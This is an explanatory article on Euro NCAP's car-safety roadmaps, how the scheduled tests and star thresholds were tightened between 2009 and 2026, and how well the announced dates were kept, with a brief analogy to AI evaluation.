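# Euro NCAP's published roadmaps: scheduled tightening of car safety tests and its lessons for AI evaluation

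## What Euro NCAP does and why it began to publish roadmaps

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tests the safety of new cars and publishes ratings of up to five stars. It is a non-profit association of governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers, and it released its first results in 1997. European law requires every new model to pass certain safety tests before it goes on sale, but no law requires a Euro NCAP rating. *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*, a keynote lecture by van Ratingen (2025), puts the number of published ratings at more than 1,000.

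For each test, Euro NCAP publishes a protocol that specifies how laboratories run and score it. It revises these protocols at regular intervals, usually to make them more demanding. Since 2009 it has also published roadmaps, which list future changes to the tests and the years in which it expects to make them. Manufacturers can use the lead time, the period between the announcement of a change and the first ratings that apply it, to prepare their cars.

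### Founders, members and money

In the mid-1990s, European law required only one full-scale crash test, in which a car struck a rigid block across its full width. The test was meant to limit how far the steering column intruded into the cabin. By then, European governments had spent two decades working together on better procedures through the European Experimental Vehicles Committee. Its researchers had produced full-scale tests for frontal and side impacts, and a test of how well car fronts protected pedestrians. There were also precedents for publishing crash results. The United States government had started its New Car Assessment Programme in 1979, and the German motoring club ADAC had begun to publish crash tests with the magazine *Auto Motor und Sport*.

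*The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest history of what came next, and was written by people who run the programme or represent its members. In November 1996 the Swedish National Road Administration, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations) and the consumer body International Testing joined the British Department of Transport in the newly formed Euro NCAP. The first results, for seven small cars, came out in February 1997. Some manufacturers attacked them strongly, which increased press interest. Some critics claimed that the criteria were so severe that no car could ever earn four stars, then the maximum, but the Volvo S40 did so in July of that year.

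From October 1998, new European rules on frontal and side impact raised the legal minimum for new vehicles, using tests from the same government research. Ward recalls in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives* that the car industry had strongly opposed the rules. Euro NCAP became an international association under Belgian law in 1998, and in 1999 it moved its operations from Britain to a permanent secretariat in Brussels.

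More members joined over time. *An Update on the Euro NCAP Safety Ratings Program* (van Ratingen and Williams, 2014) lists seven governments among the backers: France, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Luxembourg and the Catalan regional government. The others were consumer groups, motoring clubs and the British insurers' research centre, Thatcham. Four more organisations, including the German insurers' association and the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, joined as affiliate members in April 2020 (Euro NCAP, 2020). By late 2025, van Ratingen counted 16 supporting organisations. The members discuss priorities, a Board of Directors adopts the plans, and the secretariat handles the daily work. Accredited laboratories, some of which belong to members, do the testing.

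Car manufacturers are not members of Euro NCAP, but they help pay for its tests. Van Ratingen and colleagues report that manufacturers began sponsoring tests of their own cars after setting aside their initial objections. So when van Ratingen and Williams describe the association as independent of the automotive industry, this is best read as a statement about who makes its decisions.

Euro NCAP concentrates on popular models, and from the start it tested the best-selling variant of each to make the rating as relevant as possible to the market as a whole. But this meant manufacturers could sell worse-equipped versions of the same car in countries where they expected few sales, often in central, eastern and south-eastern Europe. From 2007 Euro NCAP therefore required equipment relevant to the rating to be standard across the European Union, or at least fitted to a minimum share of the cars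 sold. It raised that share each year until it reached 100% in 2012.

As a result, the programme reaches most of the market. In the third quarter of 2025, cars with a valid rating made up 78% of new registrations in the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to van Ratingen. Another 16% had a rating more than six years old, which Euro NCAP treats as expired, and only 2% were models it had never tested. The remaining 4% were new models awaiting a test.

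### Why a voluntary rating moves manufacturers

Legal tests are pass or fail, and every car in the showroom has passed, so the buyer does not learn whether a car passed narrowly or with a wide margin. Star ratings show the margin, which lets manufacturers compete on it. Euro NCAP has a slide titled "A Market for Safety" that links consumer information, competition between manufacturers and improved safety. In *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?* (2016), the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels organisation that campaigns for safer roads, credits both mandatory requirements and the voluntary rating with improving new cars.

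The history of the fifth star fits this account. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars for occupant protection, and van Ratingen and colleagues report that manufacturers then increasingly aimed for five stars with all their new models. By 2009 fleet owners, insurers and tax agencies were also increasingly using the ratings, so a manufacturer with a poor result could lose large orders as well as sales to private buyers.

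It is less certain how much private buyers contribute to the pressure on manufacturers. In its first roadmap, *Moving Forward* (2009), Euro NCAP conceded that it might not have fully achieved its original aim of influencing buying decisions. Manufacturers striving for the best possible result had become a more direct target group than consumers. The pressure may therefore come largely from manufacturers not wanting to be seen as behind a competitor.

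Euro NCAP published a pedestrian rating from the beginning, alongside its rating for adult occupants, but for years it had little effect. van Ratingen and colleagues describe an industry unwilling to make the necessary investments in the fronts of its cars. A revision of the pedestrian tests in 2002 brought moderate progress. In 2005 the Citroën C6, whose bonnet sprang up when sensors detected a pedestrian, became the first car to earn four stars for pedestrian protection, but such devices stayed uncommon until 2009. That year Euro NCAP made the pedestrian result part of the main rating and the European Union adopted a new regulation on pedestrian protection, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change. Still, the episode suggests that publishing a score is not enough if manufacturers can ignore it without serious consequences.

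### From separate ratings to a single one

Until 2008, Euro NCAP gave each car separate star ratings for adult occupant protection and pedestrian protection. The adult rating came from a frontal crash and a side crash, and Euro NCAP later added an optional test in which the car struck a pole sideways. It added a third rating, for child protection, in 2003 because most car manufacturers had left children's safety to the makers of child seats, who could not control some features of the car, such as the seat anchorages.

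By 2007 this scheme was in trouble, partly because of its own success. So many cars had five stars for adult protection that the rating became less useful to buyers each year, and the press was losing interest. This is saturation, where so many subjects score near the top that a test no longer separates them. The good results for adults also drew attention away from the weaker ones for pedestrians. According to van Ratingen and colleagues, the scheme finally had to change because it could not accommodate new electronic systems that help drivers avoid accidents.

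Until then, the ratings had dealt mainly with crash protection, meaning the structures, belts and airbags that limit injury during an impact. Crash avoidance systems act before an impact. An early example is electronic stability control, which helps the driver keep control of the car. A later one is autonomous emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes if the driver does not respond in time. A car earned no points for crash avoidance under the three old ratings, although seat belt reminders had earned points since 2002.

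In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced the separate ratings with one overall rating, again with a maximum of five stars. It combines the scores from four assessment areas, which Euro NCAP calls boxes:

- Adult occupant protection, with the frontal, side and pole crashes and a new test of how well seats protect the neck in a rear-end collision.
- Child occupant protection.
- Pedestrian protection.
- Safety assist, which at first covered seat belt reminders, speed limiters and electronic stability control.

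A car needs a good total score and a minimum percentage, or threshold, in each area, so a high score for adult occupants can no longer make up for poor pedestrian protection.

The new scheme also let Euro NCAP add a technology or a harder test without inventing a sixth star or another category of rating. The drawback is that five stars do not mean the same thing from one year to the next. A manufacturer with a car in development has to know what five stars will require when the car is finished, and Euro NCAP needs test equipment and agreed methods by then. In the introduction to *Moving Forward*, Euro NCAP gave the new rating as the reason for the plan, explaining that with its arrival the Board had recognised the need to plan and coordinate its work better.

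### The first roadmap

*Moving Forward* appeared in December 2009 and covers 2010 to 2015. The members discussed its contents between December 2008 and March 2009, vehicle manufacturers and suppliers sent comments, and the Board adopted the final version in October 2009. Its stated aims were mostly internal: to agree on the members' priorities in vehicle safety, identify the main actions, and make clear what each party could contribute. It was also meant to allow a constructive dialogue with the industry about future safety.

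The plan set three strategic goals: better methods for judging how well cars protect their occupants, continued progress for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, and tests for emerging crash avoidance systems. Euro NCAP admitted in the plan that it lagged behind in recognising real-world innovations, and the third goal addressed this weakness. It aimed to meaningfully assess at least two established crash avoidance or driver assistance technologies within five years.

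Actions are either near term (up to two years) or mid term (two to five years). In the near term, for example, Euro NCAP intended to adjust its protocols for heavy people carriers, because the existing frontal test encouraged manufacturers to build large cars stiffer than small ones, which disadvantaged whoever collided with them. An updated side impact test was planned for the mid term, with a protocol due by 2012. Each action is also assigned to one or more boxes of the rating, to which its results would apply.

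Euro NCAP considered itself too small to develop entirely new knowledge in an acceptable time, so it would have to use the work of its members and of third parties, including manufacturers and suppliers. For a new topic, it recommended communicating about it first, then introducing a simple assessment, and only then a more advanced one. Where the evidence was contradictory, it allowed itself to act as a precaution, as it had done with whiplash, a neck injury whose mechanics researchers did not understand well.

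Euro NCAP stated that its priorities reflected the combined opinions of its members, not formal impact assessments. The roadmap also does not explicitly take into account effects on the price or fuel efficiency of cars. It shows that a testing body can publicly commit to a schedule without first calculating the benefit of each test, but it gives outsiders little basis for checking whether the chosen tests were the right ones.

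Euro NCAP promised to review the actions it had implemented at least every two to three years, to check whether the new tests were effective and correct any mistakes. It would decide whether to adopt a new item only once it understood the item's full impact and context. The milestones in the plan are dates for delivering protocols. Euro NCAP would decide later when to start using the protocols in ratings, based on legislation and the state of the industry, so a manufacturer reading the plan in 2009 could not tell exactly when a new test would count towards ratings.

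### The later roadmaps

Three more plans have followed the first. Sources differ slightly on when the second was published. Van Ratingen and Williams and van Ratingen and colleagues both say 2014, while the web entry for Euro NCAP's *Roadmap 2016-2020* (2015) gives December 2015. In a presentation on this plan, Euro NCAP (2016) grouped the coming revisions into four domains, covering subjects such as occupant protection, emergency braking and lane keeping. Euro NCAP released the third plan on its twentieth anniversary (Euro NCAP, 2017). The fourth is a joint release with ANCAP, the Australasian programme, and a news list on RoadSafe's *Euro NCAP Launches Road Map 2025* page dates it to 9 November 2022.

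| Roadmap | Published | Period | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap 2020 | 2014 (web entry: December 2015) | 2016–2020 | Direct the rating at the most important real-life crash scenarios, above all through crash avoidance |
| Roadmap 2025 | 12 September 2017 | 2020–2025 | Use advanced technology to protect car occupants and other road users, and assess automated driving outside the star rating |
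| Vision 2030 | 9 November 2022 | Milestones in 2026, 2029 and 2032 | Replace the four boxes in 2026 with the four phases of an accident: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety |

Later roadmaps gave manufacturers more useful dates. The first roadmap gave only the year of a test's protocol, while Roadmap 2025 gave the year in which Euro NCAP expected the test to enter the rating. Euro NCAP had also met the industry to discuss its first thoughts before publication. Roadmap 2025 stated more explicitly that the ratings should complement the law and reward higher performance sooner than regulation required. The schedule was still not binding, and Euro NCAP cautioned in Vision 2030 that its timeline was not "set in stone".

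Euro NCAP publishes its roadmaps at irregular intervals of three to five years and revises the rating on a separate cycle. It changed the rating almost every year after 2009 and every two years from 2016. Euro NCAP (2020) wrote that it "updates and toughens" the protocols each time. The interval grew to three years with the 2026 revision, to leave more time for developing protocols and test equipment. Work on the 2029 revision had begun by November 2025.

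Such a calendar gives manufacturers time to build safer cars. It also gives them time to design to the test, which means improving a car in the tested conditions without a matching improvement in others. Euro NCAP touched on this danger as early as 2009. Whether the announced tightening kept the tests ahead of manufacturers who knew what was coming has to be judged from the dates, the star results and injuries on the road. The same question matters to AI evaluators, the organisations, inside or outside developers, that measure the capabilities, behaviour or safeguards of AI systems. They also need tests that remain informative as products improve, and they would have to decide whether a public schedule of harder tests could do for them what Euro NCAP hoped it would do for cars.

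## From roadmap to test, and whether the dates were kept

A roadmap gives manufacturers the subject of a planned test and the year it is due. Before the test can lower a car's star rating, Euro NCAP has to decide how many points it is worth, write a protocol and obtain working test equipment. Manufacturers learn more at each step, but have less time left to change their cars. The revisions of 2020 and 2023 show the process best, because Euro NCAP published a detailed plan for both in 2018 and an amended one in 2020.

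### The stages of an announcement

Euro NCAP begins by consulting the industry, as it did before Roadmap 2025. For Vision 2030, it met manufacturers, suppliers, associations and research consortia. A manufacturer that takes part finds out which subjects are under discussion and can object to them, but it does not yet have anything definite to design for.

In Roadmap 2025, Euro NCAP described each new subject in a few paragraphs, covering the accidents involved, the technology that might prevent them and the year the subject should enter the rating. The entry on driver monitoring, for instance, gave the year 2020. The reward would depend on how reliably a system detected an impaired or distracted driver, and on what the car then did. The entry gave no point values or test procedure. Since the roadmap came out in September 2017, manufacturers had a little over two years' notice of the 2020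 items and a little over four years' notice of the 2022 items.

The Ratings Group then turns the subjects into points. The group that did this for Roadmap 2025 started work in the winter of 2017. Its twelve members came from the Euro NCAP secretariat, the member organisations and the test laboratories, and none represented a car manufacturer. Its report, *Rating Review 2018*, appeared in June 2018, eighteen months before the start of 2020, and set out the points for each test and the thresholds for each star level up to 2023 (Euro NCAP, 2018). The group based the points on the potential safety benefit, how well it expected the systems to perform and the limitations of the test. It based the thresholds on recent test results and projections of future ones. A manufacturer could now see that driver monitoring would earn only one point at first, and decide whether that was worth the cost.

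All these figures were provisional because some of the protocols and test tools did not exist yet. Euro NCAP warned that it would have to confirm the figures closer to the date, particularly for the later years. It also called the introduction dates "informed assumptions" about when a technology would be on the market and available for testing. It gave no figures for 2024 and 2025 because it was too uncertain about communication between vehicles, the coming revision of European safety law and its own plan to reorganise the rating around accident scenarios.

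Only the protocol contains the exact speeds, dummies, targets and scoring rules, and manufacturers may not have it for long before it applies. CTIF's *Euro NCAP has published the new 2026 Safety Rating Protocols for vehicles*, a notice from the international association of fire and rescue services, refers to 2026 as "next year", which puts publication in 2025, at most a year before the tests took effect. Euro NCAP (2025) presented the changes to the press on 26 November, five weeks before the new year. The text can still change after the tests start. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) applied from January 2026 but had reached version 1.2 by July.

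Euro NCAP often eases a new test in, and it has used several methods:

- It can reduce a penalty for the first few years, as it did with the moving-barrier test described below.
- It can accept a weaker technology at first. In 2023 Euro NCAP let cars score for detecting a forgotten child by indirect means, but its protocol stipulated that only systems able to sense a living being would count from 2025.
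- It can observe a method before relying on it. Simulated crashes went through a monitoring phase before becoming an integral part of the assessment of far-side protection, which concerns people sitting on the side of the car away from the impact.
- It can lower the threshold temporarily. According to La Tribune Auto's *Le protocole d'évaluation Euro NCAP des technologies de sécurité embarquées profondément renforcé*, the 2026 scheme includes a "soft landing", under which the full five-star thresholds for safe driving and crash avoidance apply only from 2028.

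The last step from roadmap to test is publishing the first ratings, which can take some months. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* names the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT as the first two cars rated under the 2026 rules. Both earned five stars, and the site expected many more results in the second half of the year.

### Lead time and the life of a car model

Whether two or four years is enough depends on how early a manufacturer has to commit. A Euro NCAP spokesman told Autocar that manufacturers decide at the outset which star rating they want and under which version of the protocols. They are then under pressure to get the car into production before the version changes. Euro NCAP claimed that new test scenarios now determine product cycles and launch dates.

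Development times vary by manufacturer but usually run to several years. If a car needed four years and was due on sale in January 2020, its designers would have started in January 2016. They would have read Roadmap 2025 after twenty months of work and seen the provisional points after almost two and a half years. The designers of a car due in January 2022 would have had the roadmap from the first day and the points five months later. On this reckoning, two years' notice is too short for anything that affects the basic design, while four years is about right. In both cases the final protocol would arrive late in the project.

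The short notice for 2020 probably did less harm than these figures suggest. Most of the new items in Roadmap 2025 concerned sensors, software and information for rescuers, which a manufacturer can change later than the body structure. The 2020 changes that affected the structure, including a side impact with a heavier and faster barrier, came from the previous roadmap, so manufacturers had known about them for at least four years.

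A published date also gives manufacturers a reason to hurry. Euro NCAP rated 73 cars in 2022, more than in any year before, and only 18 in 2023, when the new tests took effect. The spokesman told Autocar that manufacturers had been eager to have their cars rated in 2022 to show that they met their original design targets. Ratings also fell because manufacturers were keeping older combustion models on sale for longer while they developed electric ones. Euro NCAP had seen such fluctuations before and was not surprised.

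A car rated before the rules tighten keeps that advantage for about six years, until its rating expires, and can pass it to later models. Euro NCAP gave the Renault Espace and Rafale ratings dated 2022 because they are twins of the Austral, which it had rated that year. The first year's results under a new test are therefore a poor guide to the cars in showrooms, most of which still have stars from earlier rules. In Vision 2030, Euro NCAP promised to strengthen its procedures for carry-over ratings like those of the Espace and Rafale.

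### One change from end to end: the moving barrier

The frontal crash test shows how long the whole process can take. In the original version, part of the car's front struck a fixed block with a crushable face. Euro NCAP acknowledged in its 2009 roadmap that this test measured only how well a car protected its own occupants in a collision with a vehicle of about the same size or class. It did not measure how well the car protected people in the other vehicle, which engineers call compatibility. The test led manufacturers to make large cars stiffer than small ones because a heavy car brings more energy to the fixed block.

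In 2009 Euro NCAP planned to tackle the problem in steps. After the adjustment for heavy people carriers, it might change the existing test or add one in which the car hit a barrier across its full width. Compatibility requirements would come last, once ongoing research had produced recommendations. The layout of the roadmap's timeline suggests that Euro NCAP expected a set of compatibility tests by about 2015.

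Part of Euro NCAP's schedule depended on other organisations. In March 2008 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules had agreed to set up a group to change the barrier in the frontal test required by law. The proposed barrier came from Renault and the French laboratory UTAC, building on earlier work by the German motoring club ADAC. Its face grows stiffer as it crushes, and its upper and lower parts differ in stiffness, so it works better with vehicles of different masses. The group was due to deliver its proposal in May 2010, and Euro NCAP wanted to match its own test to the new law if it could.

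Euro NCAP eventually set the change for 2020, in the roadmap before Roadmap 2025. In 2017 it confirmed the date and added that the test would introduce a more advanced dummy, the THOR-50M, which represents an average-sized man. In the new test the barrier sits on a trolley and moves towards the oncoming car, much as another vehicle would. Euro NCAP uses the state of the barrier afterwards to judge how much harm the front of the car would do to the other vehicle in a crash, and deducts points accordingly.

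The full penalty is eight of the test's sixteen points. Euro NCAP announced in 2018 that it would halve this to four during a two-year phase-in. In June 2020 it amended the plan, extending the rating period to three years but keeping the words "two-year phase-in" (Euro NCAP, 2020). The plan therefore leaves unclear whether the full penalty was to start in 2022 or 2023. The entry for 2023 and 2024 no longer mentions a reduction.

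Cars could first lose points for harming the occupants of another car ten years after *Moving Forward*. That gave manufacturers enough time to redesign their structures, but people in small cars waited a long time while the rating still rewarded stiff fronts on heavy cars. Euro NCAP also scheduled a brain injury assessment for the test in 2023, and it plans to review the test's crash severity because the average European car has become heavier.

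### The dates in Roadmap 2025

Roadmap 2025 is the best plan to audit, since it gives a year for each item and those years have passed. The table compares its dates with what Euro NCAP did, according to the amended plan of June 2020 and Vision 2030.

| Item | Date given in September 2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 2020 | 2020 for simple attention warnings; 2023 for systems that watch the driver directly |
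| Emergency steering | 2020 if the driver starts the manoeuvre; automatic steering not before 2022 | 2020 for the first; 2023 for the second, where the law permits it |
| Braking for pedestrians behind a reversing car | 2020 | 2020 |
| Braking at junctions | 2020 | 2020 for turning across oncoming traffic; 2023 for crossing traffic |
| Braking before a head-on collision | 2022 | 2023 |
| Simpler whiplash tests | 2020, after a postponement from 2018 | 2020 |
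| Information and technology for rescuers | 2020 | 2020 |
| Revised pedestrian and cyclist impact tests | 2022 | 2023 |
| Child presence detection | 2022 | 2023 |
| Communication between vehicles and with the road (V2X) | 2024 | No date in the 2020 plan; some connected hazard warnings now count towards speed assistance |
| Rating organised by accident scenario | In stages from 2022, complete by 2025 | New rating structure in 2026 |
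| Separate grading of assisted driving, outside the stars | Probably 2018 or 2019 | 2020 |

Every star-rating item scheduled for 2020 began that year, although two began with only their simpler part. Everything due in 2022 arrived in 2023, and the single item due in 2024 was left without a date. The dates were less accurate the further ahead they were set, as one would expect of a forecast, but the pandemic makes this pattern hard to interpret. In June 2018 the 2022 items were still on schedule, apart from braking for crossing traffic, which had already slipped from 2020 to 2022. Without the pandemic, Euro NCAP might have kept the promises it made four years ahead as well as those it made two years ahead.

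The pandemic does not explain why Euro NCAP put off deciding what to reward for V2X, which lets vehicles exchange warnings with each other and with roadside equipment. In 2017, two technical standards were competing, one based on existing wireless technology and the other on mobile networks. Euro NCAP expected much of this uncertainty to be gone by 2024. Only nine months later, it wrote that it would monitor the technology and decide what to reward once the situation was clearer. It argued that V2X is of little use until enough vehicles have it, and that manufacturers cannot achieve this alone.

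Other items depended on outsiders too. The whiplash review had missed its original date of 2018 because a United Nations working group was progressing slowly. Automatic steering needed a change in the law, and Euro NCAP had said so when it gave the date. A testing body can control when it publishes a protocol, but it has much less influence on when a standard, a law or research will be ready. The V2X entry would have been more accurate if it had stated a condition, as the steering entry did.

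The roadmap also looks more successful if we check only its dates and not the content of what was introduced. Driver monitoring entered the rating in 2020 as promised, but it started modestly. Euro NCAP had said that it would begin with systems already on the market, although the roadmap entry described cars that would detect distraction and respond to it, perhaps with a safe evasive manoeuvre. In 2022 Euro NCAP still described the technology as being "in its infancy".

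### What changed between June 2018 and June 2020

The two versions of the *Rating Review* show how Euro NCAP altered a plan that manufacturers were already using. In an intermediate version from November 2018, Euro NCAP delayed a planned rise in the thresholds for pedestrian and cyclist protection. Euro NCAP said it made the June 2020 amendments mainly because the pandemic had affected the industry and protocol development, but also because it had learned more about which new technologies and test tools would be available in time.

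The 2018 plan had one set of tests for 2020 and 2021 and another for 2022 and 2023. The largest change in the amended plan was to keep the first set for an extra year, through 2022, and move the second to 2023 and 2024. This accounts for most of the delays in the table.

A second change made the rating easier for cars already being developed or tested. In the pedestrian tests, laboratories propel dummy heads and legs at the front of the car, and a car can score up to 36 points. Euro NCAP does not want good brakes to make up for a dangerous bonnet, so a car must reach a minimum score in these impact tests before it gets any points for braking automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. The 2018 plan set the minimum at 22 points, or 61% of the total. In June 2020 Euro NCAP cut it to 18 points, or 50%. The cut applied to the rating period that had begun in January 2020 as well as to the next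 one. The list of amendments gives no separate reason for the cut.

Manufacturers that had designed their cars to reach 22 points gained nothing from the change, while those that had fallen a little short kept points they would otherwise have lost. If a tester often softens published requirements late, manufacturers may conclude that they can wait to see whether it gives way.

Other amendments concerned the tests for 2023:

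- Head-on collisions between cars went from three points to one. Euro NCAP moved the other two to crossing traffic and rear-end collisions.
- For motorcycles, a rear-end scenario replaced one in which the motorcycle crosses the car's path at a junction.
- Euro NCAP added two cyclist scenarios, in which the car turns into a cyclist's path or an occupant opens a door in front of one.
- A car turning towards a pedestrian now counted for twice as many points as in the 2018 plan.

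So the amended plan was later and in places more lenient, but it also covered some dangers that the original had left out.

In Vision 2030, Euro NCAP admitted that during "negotiations" on the 2023 protocols it had needed to postpone several items to a later revision and had sometimes softened requirements to ease the introduction of a new technology. It did not list the items, so nobody outside the talks can say how much manufacturers gained. Euro NCAP insisted that some manufacturers would still find the remaining requirements "insurmountable".

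Vision 2030 was itself late. Euro NCAP started work on it at the beginning of 2020 and intended to publish it in 2021, but the pandemic limited its contact with the industry, and the document appeared in November 2022.

### Fewer and larger revisions

Euro NCAP reported in 2018 that moving from yearly to two-year revisions had brought more stability, though it might also have made each update more substantial. This is a drawback because an unprepared manufacturer now has more new requirements to meet at once.

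The three-year cycle, which leaves more time to prepare each revision, followed a large increase in the number of tests. Automatic braking entered the rating in 2014 with tests of simple rear-end collisions, and by 2022 Euro NCAP was planning or running tests with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles in many scenarios. The organisation said it was aware of the programme's rising costs and would "scrap and build" where possible, removing old tests as it added new ones. Semana's *Carros más seguros* links the longer cycle to safety technologies that are growing more complex and interdependent.

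The interval had already grown in practice. Because of the extra pandemic year, the large revisions came in 2020, 2023 and 2026. Euro NCAP described the 2026 revision as the biggest since the overall rating began in 2009, which fits the earlier observation that longer intervals lead to bigger updates.

A slower cycle could leave the rating out of date when technology moves quickly, but Euro NCAP has kept some room to act between revisions. In Roadmap 2025, it reserved the option to test and reward important innovations that were not in the plan. The soft landing and the stricter rule for child detection also tighten the requirements on fixed dates within a cycle. Manufacturers can prepare for these steps because Euro NCAP announces them in advance. Software changes are harder to schedule, because a manufacturer can now change how a car brakes or steers by sending it an update over the internet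 after Euro NCAP has tested it. In Vision 2030, Euro NCAP promised a policy for updates that affect a car's overall performance.

### Objections to cost and pace

Some manufacturers think Euro NCAP asks for too much. Knight (2023) reported complaints in *Is NCAP making our cars too safe?* that the technology needed for five stars was becoming increasingly complex and expensive. The dispute intensified in 2025, as the 2026 revision approached. Thierry Koskas of Citroën and Denis Le Vot of Dacia argued in Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars* that they could not fit the equipment for the highest ratings and keep their cars affordable.

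Both men accepted the legal requirements, which the European Union also raises from time to time. Le Vot said that Dacia cared about protecting people in a crash but was not "chasing the stars". The Dacia Duster, which cost about £18,000 in Britain, had three stars. Koskas saw no need to go beyond the law, since governments already require what they consider necessary. He also objected to how quickly the ratings were tightening. He said the previous Citroën C3 had four stars when it was new and would now have none, although the car had not become less safe. He questioned whether drivers wanted some of the technology, and said he turned off the driver assistance in his own Citroën on every journey because it annoyed him.

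Richard Billyeald, a Euro NCAP board member who works for the British insurers' research centre, replied in the same Autocar article that the law has to set a low bar. Euro NCAP exists to show what is possible beyond it. He agreed that low prices made the task harder for Citroën and Dacia, and suggested they could improve safety in other ways, such as by making their systems easier to use. He largely agreed with Koskas about the annoying warnings. The 2026 tests address this complaint. According to Semana, Euro NCAP now judges driver assistance during real driving as well as on the test track, so that drivers will be more willing to leave it switched on.

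Euro NCAP's technical director, Richard Schram, told journalists that high sales volumes had lowered the price of advanced systems and brought them into ordinary cars. In Smy's *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive, says Euro NCAP*, Schram also describes Dacia as a brand that deliberately aims for three stars and leaves out certain systems because they are expensive. Van Ratingen, the secretary general, said at the same event that a three-star car is safe, though less safe than a five-star car, and that buyers can find five-star models in every segment of the market. In a press release about the Dacia Duster and the Suzuki Swift, however, Euro NCAP quoted him as saying that competing cars offered "considerably higher levels of safety".

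The dual rating is a compromise for cheaper brands. A manufacturer can ask for a second rating of the same car with an optional safety pack if the basic version has at least three stars. The manufacturer must offer the pack on every variant in every European market. The pack must also be on 25% of the cars sold in the first three years and on 55% in the next three. Buyers can then pay extra for five stars, but many will drive the version with fewer.

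Neither side gave figures for what five stars add to the price of a car. Schram's point about volumes is plausible for equipment that has been on the market for years, but a roadmap deals mostly with new equipment, and equipment costs the most when it is new. In describing Dacia, he also concedes that some systems are too expensive for a cheap car. Since the rating is voluntary, Dacia can choose not to compete for the top score and still sell its cars. The objection would be stronger if a poor result kept a car off the market.

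### What manufacturers know about 2029

Van Ratingen expects the cost argument to weaken. According to the Miami Herald, he said the plans for 2026 and 2029 shift the emphasis from adding hardware to making existing sensors and safety systems work together. Many modern cars already have the hardware they need, so the improvements should come mainly from software. Manufacturers would then need less lead time, because they can change software later in a car's development than its structure. Software changes would not help cheap cars that lack the sensors.

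Euro NCAP does not appear to have announced the 2029 protocols by early October 2026. A programme from carhs, a German company that trains car engineers, lists a "Rating Outlook 2029" for a conference on 2 and 3 December 2026. The speaker is Andre Seeck of the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, who chaired the Ratings Group in 2018. If Euro NCAP repeats the timetable of the last revision, the final protocols will come out in 2028. A manufacturer that needs four years to develop a car for January 2029 would have had to start in January 2025, with little guidance beyond the broad aims in Vision 2030.

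## Raising thresholds and adding tests in the star rating

Euro NCAP's protocols set the points available in each test and the percentage of points a car needs for each star. Euro NCAP can make five stars harder to earn by changing either one. If it adds a test and lowers the percentage at the same time, the lower percentage can cancel much of the new test's effect.

### From points to stars

In a crash test, instruments inside the dummies measure the loads on the head, chest and other parts. The protocol sets two limits for each measurement. A car gets full points if the reading is better than the stricter limit, none if it is worse than the looser one, and some if it falls between the two. Euro NCAP may then deduct points for other faults, such as a front end that would do serious harm to another car.

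Euro NCAP adds up the points in each assessment area, divides the total by the maximum and rounds down to a whole percentage. Its *Assessment Protocol* (2016) gives the example of a car with 25.124 of 36 points for adult occupant protection. That is 69.789%, which becomes 69%. Four stars require 70%, so the car qualifies for only three in that area.

A car's weakest area limits its overall rating. According to Euro NCAP's *Ford C-MAX* (2017), the car scored 76% for adult occupants, 60% for child occupants, 59% for pedestrians and 29% for safety assist. Under that year's thresholds, each of the first three scores was good enough for four stars, but the safety assist score was only good enough for three, so the C-MAX received three stars. The thresholds rose a few weeks later, in January 2018, when even one star required 30% for safety assist. With the same scores, the C-MAX would then have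 earned no stars.

The original scheme also required a minimum total score. In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* (2008), van Ratingen explained that this would be a weighted average of the scores in the four areas, with adult protection counting for 50%, child and pedestrian protection for 20% each and safety assist for 10%. By 2012, five stars were to require a total of 80%. A car that only just reached the five-star threshold in every area would have had a total of 73%, so it had to clearly exceed the threshold in at least one area.

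By 2016 Euro NCAP was using the weighted total only to choose the best car in each class at the end of the year. Its later tables still list an overall threshold, such as 74% for 2020, but this is the weighted average of the four area thresholds, so any car that meets all four also meets the overall one.

### Five-star thresholds from 2009 to 2024

The first three rows of the table come from van Ratingen's plan, and the others come from the rating protocols and the Ratings Group's appendices. The 2026 scheme divides the tests differently and appears in a separate table below.

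| Rating years | Adult occupants | Child occupants | Pedestrians (later also cyclists) | Safety assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 75% | 70% | 25% | 60% |
| 2010–2011 | 80% | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 2012 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| 2016–2017 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 2018–2019 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 2020–2022 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 2023–2024 | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The early increases in the thresholds for pedestrian protection were large enough to lower the rating of an unchanged car. In its review of the 2009 results, Euro NCAP (2010) lists the Volvo C30 with 91% for adults, 78% for children, 26% for pedestrians and 71% for safety assist. These scores met every five-star requirement in 2009, though the pedestrian score did so by only one percentage point. The same scores would have earned four stars in 2010 and three in 2012. Euro NCAP warned that star ratings from 2012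 were more demanding than earlier ones and that people should not compare them directly.

The adult threshold, by contrast, has been 80% since 2010, but Euro NCAP has other ways of making the adult tests harder.

### Ways of making the rating harder

A higher threshold is the easiest change for manufacturers to understand, because they can compare it with their existing cars' scores. It also seems to work quickly. *Euro NCAP adds Autonomous Emergency Braking assessment for 2014* (2013), an article from the car industry information service MarkLines, reported that significantly more models scored 60% or more for pedestrian protection in 2012, and concluded that manufacturers had been making special efforts.

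Euro NCAP can also replace a test with a harder version. In 2015 it was due to introduce a side impact barrier that van Ratingen and Williams describe as heavier, stiffer and wider than the old one. In 2020 it raised the test speed to 60 km/h and the barrier's mass to 1,400 kg. In 2009 a car earned points for electronic stability control simply by having it, but track tests followed in 2011. The threshold table does not show such changes. They can also take a test well beyond what the law requires. Since 2022, new types of car in the European Union have needed a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit. The European Transport Safety Council reports in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that Euro NCAP now checks on real roads whether these systems display the correct speed limits.

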